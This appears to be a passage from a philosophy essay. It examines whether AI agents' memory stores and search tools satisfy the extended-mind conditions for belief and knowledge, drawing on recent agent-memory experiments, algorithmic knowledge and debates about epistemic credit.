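In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) turn the conditions of constant presence and easy access into a time limit. They argue that a store can serve as an agent's working memory only if using it takes little time compared with one reasoning step (one call to the model). A cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds to answer, while a store inside the agent's own program takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

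Let r be the time for a reasoning step, c the time for a lookup (including the time to compute the query's embedding) and f the number of lookups per step. Lookups then take fc out of a total of r + fc. If a designer allows memory at most a share β of the total, then fc can be no larger than β(r + fc). Solving for f gives the number of lookups that the agent can afford at each step:

f_max = β/(1 − β) × r/c

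With β at 10% and steps of one second, lookups can take about 111 milliseconds per step. When the store and the embedding are both local, a lookup takes 0.1166 milliseconds, so the agent can make about 953 per step. If a service on the network computes the embedding, a lookup takes about 202 milliseconds and the agent can make only 0.55 per step. If the store is also in the cloud, a lookup takes 312 milliseconds and the agent can make 0.36 per step, or roughly one every three steps.

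This limit is too strict as a reading of the 1998 conditions. Clark and Chalmers describe Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and say she believes the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can retrieve that information without a struggle. Otto takes seconds to find an entry, far longer than any cloud database, so his notebook would also fail the limit. Khan and Lipizzi accept this consequence and classify the notebook as extended long-term memory, not working memory. Their limit may separate those two kinds of memory, but a slow store could still hold beliefs. The museum's assistant needs only one lookup to answer its visitor, and a delay of a tenth of a second doesn't affect whether the store contains the closing time.

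Speed affects what an agent can get done. In their main experiment, Khan and Lipizzi gave two small GPT-5 models 24 security alerts over four turns. Half the alerts were reworded versions of earlier ones. The models had access to only the last four exchanges, so they couldn't catch every repeat. When a model selected an alert to investigate, ordinary code first checked a store of past investigations and blocked any repeat. The code could spend at most 100 milliseconds per turn on these checks, and Khan and Lipizzi varied how long each check took.

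With the local store, neither model repeated any of the 12 investigations. When each lookup took an extra 15 milliseconds, the models repeated about 1.5 on average. The average rose to between 4.0 and 4.4 at 30 milliseconds, 6.2 at 50 milliseconds, and 7.2 for both models at 110 milliseconds. The lookups would have returned the same correct answers at every speed, so the repeats happened only because the code didn't have time to make some of the checks.

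The result at 110 milliseconds follows largely from the 100-millisecond budget, which was too short for a lookup, so the code made no checks. When the experimenters raised the limit to 500 milliseconds for the smaller model, repeats fell to 1.6. A simpler design, which copied the store's contents into the context once at the start of each turn, averaged 0.6 and 0.4 repeats. Only the local store had no repeats on any set of alerts, and its advantage should grow when agents take more steps per turn. But the per-turn design did nearly as well, which weakens the case that memory must be available at every step. Khan also developed the fast store used in the tests.

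Khan and Lipizzi say that this arrangement meets the endorsement condition by construction, because the code always consults the store and acts on the answer. It's less clear whose endorsement this is. The model has already decided to repeat an investigation when the code stops it, so the model itself doesn't remember the earlier one, though the model and code together perhaps do. This experiment is therefore better evidence of memory in the deployed system than in the model.

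In the other experiment, the model had to read the memory store itself. A user planning a trip mentioned five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, and at the end of six turns asked the agent to list them. The agent could see only the last four messages. Without any aid, four models from the GPT-5 family scored 0 out of 5 in every run. With tools for saving and recalling facts, they averaged between 3.6 and 4.8, and every fact they missed was in the store. The agents had saved the same requirements repeatedly in different words, creating up to 17 entries. They read the store once per run, with a tool that returned eight entries, and duplicates took up some of those places.

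The agents repeated every requirement that the tool returned, so they met the automatic endorsement condition in the sense that matters for Otto, although Khan and Lipizzi conclude that they failed it. They did fail constant presence, because they wrote throughout the conversation but consulted the store only once, and easy access, because one reading of eight entries couldn't reach everything. The experimenters largely determined when the agents read, by instructing them to recall when the user asked for earlier information, which happened only at the end. Adding a check that silently discarded duplicate notes recovered most of the missing memories and raised the averages to between 4.8 and 5.0, with no change to how the agents read.

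### Indexes, and models that ignore them

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) treats a model's context as a page and counts how many pages an agent must read to find one item, depending on how the store is organised. If a store of N pages has no index, the agent reads (N + 1)/2 pages on average and N at worst. If the store is organised as a tree, in which each index page divides the remaining material into b parts, the agent reads at most log_b N index pages, rounded up, plus the page it is looking for. For 1,000 pages and b = 10, that is about 500 pages on average without the index and at most 4 with it. The gap widens if the agent adds a page at each step of a long task and searches the store each time. Over T steps, the total number of pages read grows roughly as T² without an index and as T log T with one.

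The mathematics is standard database theory, but applying it to agents is new. It matters for easy access because the arrangement of documents can determine whether they are readily available or practically out of reach. An agent's own notes are often harder to access than outside documents. Mainen observes that most agents search those documents through an index but keep their own earlier work as one long conversation history.

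To test the theory, Mainen had GPT-4o-mini look up values in stores with ten entries to a page. With 500 random entries in no order, the model read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. Shuffling the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages cut accuracy from 94% to 58%. The model evidently relied on the index, much as Otto would rely on a notebook that someone had altered. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, could find entries on sorted pages in about five page reads by repeatedly halving the range, but it also needed only one with an index.

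The results were very different when the entries were encyclopedia facts about words such as "acetylene", which the model had met in training. GPT-4o-mini had a two-level index that listed sections and then the pages within each one. It answered 90% of questions correctly with stores of up to 100 entries, but only 27% with 200. In most of the trials with 200 entries, it never opened a page of facts and instead produced plausible answers from its weights until it reached its limit of 100,000 tokens. The spare copy in the weights raised a mainly philosophical problem in the case of Digital Andy, but in these trials it kept the model from using the store.

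Mainen attributes the poor result to familiarity, because the same two-level index worked well with random strings and perfectly with numbers. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored 100% on 200 encyclopedia facts and 90% on 500 with a simpler one-level index. The model seems to have bypassed the store when the material was both familiar and took more steps to reach. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and newer models may follow the procedure more reliably.

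Mainen explicitly links the work to extended cognition, arguing that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model alone, provided that it treats the store as authoritative and doesn't bypass it. The proviso is a sensible addition to the Clark–Chalmers conditions, since a store doesn't help a model that ignores it. The theorem supports only the claim that the index reduces searching. A library catalogue saves a human reader just as much searching, and the coupling objection applies to both.

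### Memory left in the surroundings

Even an agent that keeps no notes may need less memory because of what it can see around it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that a different observation came earlier. In the paper's example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the fold, she can be certain that she earlier saw the page unfolded.

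They prove that if a history of observations contains an artifact, it can lose at least one observation without becoming less useful for predicting the next one. In symbols, I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′), where H is the full history, H′ is the shortened one, O_{t+1} is the next observation and I measures how much information one thing gives about another. The agent can drop that earlier observation from its memory because the artifact already implies it.

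Martin and colleagues then tested simple learning programs, not language models, on finding a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. They measured a program's internal memory by the number of weights it could adjust. A program with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the grid earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no marked path. In another version, the program left a fading trail as it moved. With 256 weights per action, it did at least as well as a larger program that left no trail. The programs received no extra reward for making or following trails.

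A program can easily read a trail when it is nearby, but the trail doesn't meet the past-endorsement condition because the program never accepted anything. This fits the view that past endorsement was never essential to memory. However, geometric landmarks and a randomly drawn path, which recorded nothing about the program's past, also let smaller programs match larger ones in some comparisons. The experiments therefore show that a helpful environment can substitute for internal memory. Rupert's embedded view and the extended view predict this equally well. Similarly, a coding agent that opens a half-finished file can see which parts are done, although nobody left a note.

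### Which conditions fail, and where

Past endorsement fails most widely, because a model rarely has any part in choosing what goes into a document store or onto the web. This isn't a fault in any component, and Clark and Chalmers proposed the condition only tentatively. Among the other three conditions, constant presence fails most often in these studies, usually because of how the system is set up. GPT-4o-mini could skip the encyclopedia pages because the software let it choose whether to read them, and the trip-planning agents read their notes only once because their instructions tied reading to a request. The model is also partly responsible when it has a choice and chooses badly. Software that searches every time removes this failure but brings back the agency problem.

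Endorsement is harder to assess, because a model can fail to act on a memory for several reasons. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as a refund that a customer had agreed to. In the hardest tasks, the user changed the fact in a later session. A memory that searched past sessions by meaning put the current value in the context in 55 cases, and agents running on GPT-4.1 mini acted on it in only 30. The automatic scoring missed some uses where the agent had reformatted the value, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

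A good part of this failure came from the store rather than from the model failing to endorse what it retrieved. The search returned old values along with current ones, with nothing to show which was newer, so an agent that paid out the old refund had endorsed its memory but picked the wrong entry. Otto would have the same trouble with a notebook that gave two addresses for one museum. When Mishra and Mishra used a store that overwrote old facts, agents completed between 75% and 100% of these tasks, depending on the field, compared with 35% to 70% with the search.

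Part of the problem was in the model itself. Even when given complete transcripts of the earlier sessions in order, agents in one field failed to use all the facts they needed in up to half of the tasks that required several facts. Organizing the memory better would not have helped, since everything was already in the context.

A short memory file comes closest to Otto's notebook when the agent writes it and overwrites old entries, and the software loads it in full at the start of every session. Such a file can meet all four conditions about as well as the notebook does, except that it is doubtful whether a model accepts anything consciously. A large document store behind a search tool is much less like the notebook. "The Extended Mind" (1998) concluded that the internet would probably fail the conditions, and that still looks right for the open web.

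## Whether a model with search knows everything it could look up

Almost nothing on the web meets the past-endorsement condition, but dropping that condition leads to cognitive bloat, crediting an agent with far too many beliefs and far too much knowledge. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* gives the example that Otto would have beliefs about every phone number he could get from directory enquiries. Rupert thinks this is absurd, since nobody would ordinarily say that Otto knows those numbers.

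Smartphones made the problem much bigger. Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, imagines that Otto buys a phone, finds that typing "MoMA New York" gets him the address faster than his notebook does, and throws the notebook away. It would be strange to say that he forgot where the museum is by switching to a better method. But if he still believes the address, he seems to believe the address of almost every other major museum as well, because he can get at them all in the same way. Ludwig's other character, Laura, checks Wikipedia whenever her memory fails. The argument about her can be set out in steps:

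1. Otto believes what is in his notebook because he always has it, can use it easily and accepts what he finds there.
2. Laura always has Wikipedia, can use it easily for simple facts and accepts what she finds there.
3. So Laura believes millions of simple facts that she has never read, such as the birth dates of Moroccan politicians.
4. A true belief that a reliable process sustains is knowledge.
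5. Wikipedia is reliable about these facts, so Laura knows the true ones.

Step 4 is the reliabilist view of knowledge, which Pedersen and Bjerring use in *Extended knowledge overextended?* to get from extended belief to extended knowledge. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a fault in an earlier step.

If the company running assistants for two hundred museums gives its model a tool that searches all their websites, the same reasoning implies that the model already knows when one small museum on the list closes on Thursdays, even if nobody has ever asked. Ludwig, drawing on an objection by Smart, does limit Laura's knowledge to facts she can access easily. Darwin's birth date qualifies because it is in the first sentence of his Wikipedia article, but Laura would have to scroll to learn that he became secretary of a geological society in 1838, so that fact doesn't. A language model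 can read the whole article in seconds, so for a model the explosion would include far more than first sentences. The argument is weaker if the model has to call the tool itself and often doesn't, since the web is then not constantly present.

### Requiring endorsement or authorship

The obvious fix is to require that the model has already endorsed the information. The model never accepted the small museum's page, so by this standard it doesn't believe what is on it. This requirement solves the problem, but it excludes nearly all retrieved text, including pages the model uses every day, and leaves only the notes an agent saves for itself.

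Ludwig argues that the condition is also arbitrary. Suppose Laura edits Wikipedia in bulk. She has updated the population of Tijuana but not that of Guadalajara, and she no longer remembers which articles she changed. She looks up both cities in the same way, yet the condition implies that she knows one population and not the other. Clark and Chalmers call their view *active* externalism because the notebook guides behavior in the present, but Laura's two cases differ only in what she did in the past. The museum assistant could easily end up in Laura's position. Its memory file might contain one closing time that it checked and saved, and another that the company's software copied from a spreadsheet. Anyone trying to predict the assistant's answers would treat the two entries alike.

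History does matter in some sciences, and biologists, for example, often define species partly by ancestry. Ludwig replies that shared ancestry explains a great deal about organisms, while Laura's forgotten edits explain nothing about what she does. His reply seems right for belief, but perhaps not for memory, because remembering something normally requires having learned it. Carter and Kallestrup, as Pedersen and Bjerring describe their later work, apply the condition only where a resource is supposed to preserve beliefs. Their character Telo\* carries a phone book everywhere but has never looked at most of its entries, so those entries don't preserve beliefs he already had. On this view, an unread web page can't be part of the assistant's memory, though it can give the assistant a new belief each time the software fetches it.

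Even requiring past endorsement doesn't stop the bloat. Pedersen and Bjerring describe Lone, who spends a month pasting facts from reliable sources into a searchable document on her phone, consciously accepting each one. By the end she has the birth dates of all past Academy Award winners, the first 10,000 entries in the 17 times table and 20 years of exchange rates between the dollar and the Korean won. She meets all four conditions, so she has what they call *restricted omniscience*, knowledge of everything about some narrow subject. An agent could do the same for two hundred museums much faster, by opening every page and saving a note on each.

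William Lycan suggested to Rupert, without endorsing it, the weaker requirement that the subject caused the entry to be there. Rupert answers that a single keystroke can create an enormous database. An agent can write a short script that copies two hundred websites into its store, so it selects the sites and causes the entries without reading them. Requiring the agent to have understood what it saved would bring back most of the past endorsement requirement.

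### Beliefs and readiness to believe

The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A model that can look up a page but hasn't read it seems to have only a disposition to believe what the page says, like a visitor at a museum's door who hasn't yet read the sign. The model will form a belief, or something like one, when the page enters its context.

This is the most natural reply to the bloat argument, but it also counts against Otto's beliefs, because he has to read his notebook before he can act on it. Anyone who wants to keep Otto's beliefs and reject Laura's needs another difference between them. One candidate is whether the information affects reasoning when nobody asks for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as fixed points in deliberation. People who believe that it is raining tend to treat this as true wherever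 it is relevant to their reasoning, not only when someone asks about the weather.

Suppose a visitor tells the museum's assistant that she finishes work at 5:30 on Thursday and would like ideas for the evening. If the model believed that the museum closes at 8 pm, it would have a reason to suggest the museum. But its weights favour 5 pm, so it may well leave the museum out, and it doesn't search because nothing seems to be missing. The false time then shapes the plan as a belief would, while the correct page has no effect. Searching on every question might not help much, because the search would be for things to do in the evening, and a page of opening hours could rank low.

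Otto does better on this test, because he consults his notebook before nearly everything he does. Some of what is on his phone also passes. For example, an address matters mainly when he wants to go somewhere, and then he looks it up. So the test reduces the explosion in what counts as knowledge but doesn't eliminate it, which is perhaps all a defender of Otto can expect. If a model searches only when it notices a gap, the test excludes most of the web from what the model knows.

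### Requiring that entries keep up with the evidence

Wikforss proposes a stricter condition, which Pedersen and Bjerring discuss. Information counts as a belief only if it responds to the subject's evidence and interacts directly with the subject's other beliefs and desires. In their example, a schoolgirl, Sophie, believes that all birds can fly and therefore that ostriches can. When she learns that ostriches can't, she drops both beliefs. If they were entries in Otto's notebook, he would have to find and correct each one by hand.

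The museum's page fails this condition because it changes when the museum's staff edit it, not when the model learns something. If a curator tells the assistant during a conversation that the museum will close at 6 pm this Thursday, the page still lists 8 pm, and so does any note the assistant saved earlier. If the museum changes its regular hours and the staff edit the page, the page becomes correct without the model receiving any evidence. Updating this way is useful in a reference work, but it counts against calling the page one of the model's beliefs.

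Pedersen and Bjerring object that the condition depends on the state of technology. They imagine Lone with a brain implant that stores what she accepts and revises it automatically. When she learns that Jimi Hendrix was born on November 27 and not September 18, the implant replaces the date and changes his star sign from Virgo to Sagittarius. The implant meets Wikforss's condition, so Lone's restricted omniscience returns. An AI agent would need only a program that finds the notes affected by a new fact and rewrites them. A memory that overwrites old values already does a small part of this.

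It is less clear that this is an objection. Wikforss allows that a device of this kind could hold beliefs, and if a store adjusted to everything its owner learned, it would no longer seem odd to say that the owner believed its contents. A more serious problem is that a strict version of the condition would exclude many ordinary beliefs, because people often learn something new and go on believing things that it rules out.

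Carter and Kallestrup try to limit knowledge instead of belief. They discuss Keith Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp, who doesn't know that a tiny thermometer in his head gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. They say he has beliefs but not knowledge, and suggest that a knower must accept that the source of a belief exists, and perhaps also that it is reliable. A model whose software pastes unlabelled passages into its context is a little like Truetemp. But many assistants have instructions that describe their search tools, and Lone made her document herself, so the added conditions don't prevent most of the explosion.

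### Accepting the explosion

Ludwig suspects that the conclusion is less absurd than it first appears. He restricts it to simple facts such as addresses and populations, and separates knowing these from understanding a subject. Laura can know many facts about Darwin without understanding his scientific work. The same distinction addresses Katalin Farkas's example of Lotte, who carries a 37-volume history of Europe on an electronic reader. We can say that Lotte knows many dates and still deny that she is a historian.

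The view that a model knows everything it could look up causes more problems when the model searches the open web than when it searches Wikipedia. Wikipedia usually gives one population for a city, but the web may hold both a 2019 page saying that a museum closes at 5 pm and a current page giving a different time. One wording of the query finds the old page and another finds the new one. If the model believes whatever it could look up, it believes both. The view also implies that two models with the same search tool know the same simple facts, even if one of them rarely searches when it should. People choosing between the two would then need a word other than "knowledge" for the difference they care about.

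### What an agent's own procedure can answer

Logicians have a similar but much older problem. In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows a proposition φ if φ is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. This is *implicit knowledge*, written Kφ. Under this definition, every agent is *logically omniscient*, meaning it knows all logical truths and everything that follows from what it knows. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message may implicitly know what it contains, even if cracking the code would take centuries. An assistant with two hundred accurate pages in its store would implicitly know how many of the museums close before 6 pm, though no page gives the total.

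In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, added a procedure for working out answers. The procedure A takes a proposition φ and the agent's local data ℓ, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of φ, written Xφ, exactly when

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

A "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is false, and a "?" means that the procedure couldn't determine whether the agent knows φ. The agent must also be able to use the procedure. For any question, either a rule that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No" will give the right answer, but that doesn't help an agent that can't tell which rule to apply. Halpern and colleagues therefore make the procedure part of the agent's state.

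*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests that knowing something often means having such a procedure and being able to get an answer in a reasonable time. It also warns that this account can still lead to omniscience. If an agent that can efficiently compute two things can always efficiently compute their sum, then by repeating the step, the agent can efficiently compute anything. The museum assistant can look up one closing time quickly, and comparing two takes only a little longer. Finding the average closing time of every museum in the world just takes more of the same steps, yet few people would say that the assistant already knows it.

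To see why errors matter, take 100 museums and ask of each whether it closes at 8 pm on Thursday. A simple procedure reads the page that the search ranks first. It returns "Yes" if the page gives 8 pm, "No" if the page gives another time, and "?" if the search finds nothing. Suppose that ten of the pages are out of date and wrongly give 8 pm. A more careful procedure returns "?" unless the page carries this month's date, and the museums guarantee that such pages are right. These invented figures show what might happen:

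| Procedure | Correct "Yes" | Wrong "Yes" | Correct "No" | "?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Careful | 30 | 0 | 25 | 45 |

With the simple procedure, the agent has "algorithmic knowledge" that each of 50 museums closes at 8 pm, but only 40 of them do. This is why Halpern and colleagues call X, as defined, a notion of belief. It becomes knowledge if the procedure is *sound*, meaning that the agent implicitly knows φ whenever the answer is "Yes" and doesn't whenever the answer is "No". The careful procedure is sound, so its 30 "Yes" answers are knowledge. The simple procedure's correct answers are more like seeing the one real barn, because an old page would have produced the same "Yes".

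Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a procedure that always returns "?" never makes a mistake. Halpern and colleagues call a procedure *complete* if it never returns "?", and they connect completeness with expertise. The careful procedure gives up some expertise for soundness. A designer can also ask for soundness only on a limited class of questions, such as the hours of museums with dated pages. But the agent must be able to recognise that class, because otherwise we could make any procedure look sound by counting only the questions it happened to get right.

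For error-prone procedures, Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, measure how strongly an answer supports a claim. The answer's weight is the probability of getting it if the claim is true, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose that half of the 20 museums without a page close at 8 pm. The simple procedure then returns "Yes" for 40 of the 50 museums that close at 8 pm and for 10 of the 50 that don't, so the weight of a "Yes" is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. The probability that a "Yes" is correct also depends on how many museums close at 8 pm. In a region where only 5 museums in 100 do, the same error rates would give the same weight, but the procedure would return "Yes" correctly for 4 museums and wrongly for 19, so only about 17% of its "Yes" answers would be correct.

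Halpern and Pucella also let a procedure consult the world, as a robot does when it uses a sensor to measure the distance to a wall. A live web search is similar. Before the search, the assistant's local data are the same whether the museum closes at 5 pm or 8 pm, so the assistant doesn't implicitly know that it closes at 8 pm. A procedure that returns "Yes" from the live page therefore fails the strict definition of soundness, even if the page is never wrong. This problem disappears if an accurate page is part of the local data. The logic doesn't determine what counts as part of the agent, so the modeller has to decide.

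Timing raises the same difficulty. Halpern and colleagues require the procedure to finish within one *round*, a unit of activity whose length the modeller sets. If a round is one call to the model, the search result arrives in a later round, and the assistant knows the closing time only after reading the page. If a round covers the whole exchange with the visitor, the assistant knew the closing time all along. Algorithmic knowledge is a good way to describe what a system could reliably answer on request, but it can't be used to refute the bloat argument, because with a long enough round the assistant counts as knowing everything it could look up.

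### Predicting what one can answer without the search

People with search engines may not notice where their own knowledge stops. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 participants. In the first, as The Psychologist describes it, people answered ten general-knowledge questions either alone or with Google. They then rated their agreement with statements about their memory ("I have a better memory than most people"), their thinking ("I am smart") and their access to information (whether they know where to look for answers they don't have). Those who had used Google rated their own memory and thinking more highly, as well as their access. Ward also found that people who had used Google expected to know more in future without it.

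A believer in extended minds could defend the higher ratings, since a person together with Google has a better memory than the person alone. But the prediction about doing without the internet is wrong wherever we draw the boundary of the mind. Ward's results therefore show that people can misjudge what they would still know if they lost the connection, but not that online information is never part of what people know.

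In a similar test for a language model, the experimenter would ask it, before each question, how likely it is to answer correctly from its weights alone and how likely with search. The experimenter would then run it both ways and compare the results with the predictions. Asking only for confidence in the final answer would miss the error that Ward found, because a model could be right about its accuracy with search and badly wrong about its accuracy without it. The questions should include facts that have changed since training, like the museum's hours, because a model with a firm but outdated answer in its weights is likely to misjudge whether it needs to search.

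The two predictions differ in kind. In the 1994 framework, an agent always implicitly knows whether it has algorithmic knowledge of something, because that depends only on its own procedure and data. The same holds, at least in principle, for what a model can answer from its weights, although the model may be bad at working it out. It doesn't hold for live search, because two situations can look identical to the model before it searches even though the museum has taken its page down in one of them.

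A model that decides when to search is already acting on a rough prediction of this sort. If it underrates its weights, it searches unnecessarily, and if it overrates them, it skips a search it needed. In Mainen's trials with familiar encyclopedia facts, GPT-4o-mini often answered without opening a page. This looks like the second error, but Mainen didn't ask the model for predictions. The model may have expected to be right, or it may just have failed to follow the lookup procedure, and each problem would need a different remedy.

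## Who deserves the credit for a tool-assisted answer

Suppose the museum's assistant does search, reads the current page and correctly answers 8 pm. Many philosophers would still ask how much of this success was the model's own. According to the *ability condition*, people know something only if their true belief is due to their own cognitive ability. If a model has states enough like beliefs, the same condition implies that they count as knowledge only if the model's own skill helps to explain why they are true.

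Philosophers add this condition because reliability alone doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge. *What "Extended Me" Knows* (Clark 2015) discusses Temp, a character Duncan Pritchard used in a 2010 article. Temp forms beliefs about the temperature of his room by looking at a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading. Temp is always right, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because his beliefs don't respond to it. An assistant would be in Temp's position if the museum's director told the staff to stay open until whatever closing time the assistant had given that day.

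The condition comes in two strengths:

- **Strong version.** People know something if and only if they believe it truly and their success is *primarily* creditable to their own cognitive ability.
- **Weak version.** If people know something, their success is creditable *to a significant degree* to their own cognitive ability.

The strong version is a complete definition of knowledge, and it explains why knowledge is worth more than a lucky guess. We admire a darts player who keeps hitting the bull's-eye, but less so if we learn that the dart steers itself. The weak version allows for more outside help, but it can't define knowledge by itself. The man who took a robot for a dog, and was right by luck, still used good eyesight, so he meets the weak version even though he lacks knowledge.

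### Directions from a stranger

The strong version faces a problem even without tools, when a person relies on someone else's help. In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2008) describes Morris, who arrives at the train station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. She is a lifelong resident and tells him that it is two blocks east, which he immediately believes. Lackey argues that Morris now knows where the tower is, but that the passer-by deserves most of the credit. Morris used some judgment, since he would not have asked a toddler and would have been suspicious if she had said that the tower was in France, but that judgment hardly explains why he is right about the two blocks.

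Wayne Riggs replies that Morris doesn't know, because believing a random stranger is a terrible practice. John Greco replies that if Morris does know, it is because he can tell good informants from bad ones, so he deserves credit. Lackey responds to both that an honest local and a competent-looking liar seem much the same. If knowledge required telling them apart, we wouldn't know the name of a woman who introduces herself on a plane, and a student new to physics could learn nothing from a teacher.

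Lackey accepts that people can share credit, as a quarterback does for a touchdown pass, so Morris and the passer-by might share it too. But she thinks that crediting Morris on this basis sets the standard too low. She compares him with Fiona, who drives past the only real barn among many fakes and correctly believes it is a barn. Fiona's eyesight contributes far more to her true belief than Morris's choice of informant contributes to his, yet most philosophers say that Fiona doesn't know. Any standard that credits Morris will therefore credit Fiona too.

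Ernest Sosa accepts this result and grants Fiona a basic kind of knowledge. Lackey then offers a harder case. Isabella works for three days on a long proof. One night her roommate secretly removes a negation sign, and the next night the roommate adds one elsewhere. The two changes cancel out, so Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She deserves a good share of the credit, but she doesn't know that the conclusion is true. This seems decisive against defining knowledge by partial credit, but it doesn't count against the weak version, which says only that knowledge requires some credit.

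### Otto's wife and the baggage scanner

Pritchard argued that cases involving mind-extending tools also support the weak version. If Otto sets up his own notebook, he can take most of the credit for what he gets from it. But if his wife sets it up, teaches him to use it and maintains it, it is hard to say whether his successes are primarily to his credit, although he still seems to know when his next doctor's appointment is.

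In *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, Vaesen (2010) attacks the strong version more directly. He begins with a man who uses a working thermometer, and suggests that its manufacturer deserves some credit for the man's true beliefs, since we would blame the manufacturer if the readings were wrong. Vaesen admits that this case is weak, because the man chose the thermometer and decided to trust it, and because without it he would have had no belief about the temperature rather than a false one. Vaesen therefore looks for a case where the person has little control and the tool makes the difference between a false belief and a true one.

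Vaesen's case concerns Sissi, who inspects X-ray images of luggage at an airport. The work is so dull that inspectors' performance falls by almost half within 30 minutes. To keep them alert, new scanners, which Sissi's supervisor Joseph helped design, occasionally add a false image of an illegal object. When Sissi clicks on one, she sees a message saying it was a test. One day she spots a real bomb, which we may suppose she would have missed with the old scanner. Her faculties are the same with either machine, so Vaesen concludes that the new scanner is the main reason she is right. Sissi knows about the bomb, but she doesn't deserve most of the credit for spotting it.

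The museum answer fits this pattern closely. The model's weights are the same whether or not it searches, but searching changes its answer from 5 pm, which is false, to 8 pm, which is true.

In *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology*, Kelp (2011) replies that these cases raise no new problem. He replaces the scanner with a drug that keeps Sissi alert, and the notebook with a medicine that keeps Otto's own memory working. Nobody's mind extends into a tool in these versions, but the puzzle remains. If we take the drug for granted, Sissi's eyesight seems to be the main cause of her success. If we compare inspectors with and without the drug, Joseph's work seems more important. Who gets credit therefore depends on what a conversation takes for granted, which apparently isn't true of knowledge.

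The museum case supports Kelp on this point. If we compare the assistant with and without its search, the search gets the credit. If we keep the page the same and compare the assistant's model with a weaker model that reads Friday's hours by mistake, the assistant's model gets the credit. Both comparisons are accurate, so we can't use either one to decide who primarily deserves the credit.

Kelp describes two existing solutions. Greco argues that we call people knowers in order to pick out good informants, so it matters whether their abilities work and how they use them, but not who supplied or maintains those abilities. Sosa argues that the true belief must manifest a competence, meaning a disposition that would make success likely in normal conditions. Sissi has such a disposition when she uses the new scanner, regardless of what anyone is discussing.

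Sosa's solution is less helpful with tools than Kelp suggests, because the definition of competence includes a clause that Kelp leaves out. Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, quotes the full definition, which says that a competence has "its basis resident in the competent agent". Sissi meets this condition because her alertness is her own. But the assistant's disposition to give correct closing times depends partly on a search index, so we would first have to settle whether the index is part of the agent.

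Wheeler makes a similar point about Sissi. If the scanner is part of an extended Sissi, the credit is hers. If it is only an aid, the case shows at most that people who use aids can know things without deserving credit. He also thinks the case is unusual. Someone who looks up a fact on a phone, from a source they know to be reliable, uses their own perception and judgement and so earns credit, even if the phone isn't part of their mind.

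Vaesen ends by proposing that a knower's abilities need only be an important part of the cause, which is close to Pritchard's weak version. This standard is more sensible for AI systems, since many people and programs contribute to almost any answer that comes from a search.

### Monitoring a source

The weak version still needs a way to decide which abilities are a person's own. Greco imagines a brain lesion whose only relevant effect is to make people believe they have a brain lesion. The belief is always true and arises inside the head, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. Greco argues that this is because the process isn't *integrated* with the rest of the person's cognitive character.

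According to Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, integration requires a person's abilities to be connected well enough that the person would notice and respond if something went wrong. As long as nothing seems wrong, people can rely on a process without having, or being able to give, positive reasons to trust it, as they rely on their eyesight. Palermos argues that tools can meet this requirement too, and that we have to allow this to explain how scientists know things through complex instruments.

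Pritchard's 2018 article describes two signs of integration. One is that information flows both ways, as when something a person sees brings back a memory and the memory changes where they look next. The other is that the person responds to conflicts between sources by discounting one, reconciling them or waiting for more evidence. Neither sign requires the person to reflect on why the process is reliable, which makes both easier to look for in software.

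Pritchard doesn't think intellectual virtues, such as conscientiousness, can extend into tools in this way, because having such a virtue requires a person to endorse it consciously and to care about the truth. But he doesn't think knowledge requires these virtues, so on his view an assistant could have the abilities needed for knowledge without being conscientious.

### Fluent use and careful use

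Clark sees a tension between integration and the extended mind. In Pritchard's version of the case, he points out, Otto notices his memory fading and deliberately adopts a notebook to compensate. Clark and Chalmers left out this awareness on purpose, since people ordinarily use their memory without inspecting it. The notebook may give Otto knowledge if he treats it as something to check, but then it looks like outside equipment. If he uses it without a thought, it looks more like part of his mind, but he no longer seems to take the care that would earn him credit.

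Clark answers that the checking can be unconscious. Suppose Temp's helper takes every Wednesday off. Temp might notice that his plans go wrong on Wednesdays and decide to ignore the thermometer on those days. Clark also imagines Temp2, who never notices the pattern. Her brain comes to associate the word "Wednesday" on her computer screen with bad readings, and on Wednesdays she pays no attention to the thermometer. If the helper began taking Tuesdays off instead, her habits would slowly change to match.

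Clark draws here on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. According to the theory, the brain also estimates how reliable each source is, so it gives less weight to vision in fog. The same mechanism could weigh what Otto reads in his notebook without Otto thinking about the notebook's reliability. Clark still sees a use for conscious checking, such as when someone gets a strange result from a calculator and asks whether the device is faulty or they typed the wrong number.

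This resolves the tension if unconscious monitoring is enough for credit. Critics could object that Temp2's brain deserves the credit and that she herself has done nothing. Clark concedes that his view amounts to a sophisticated form of reliabilism, in which the brain estimates the reliability of its own sources. That seems acceptable, since we don't require people to consciously monitor their eyesight before we say they know what they see.

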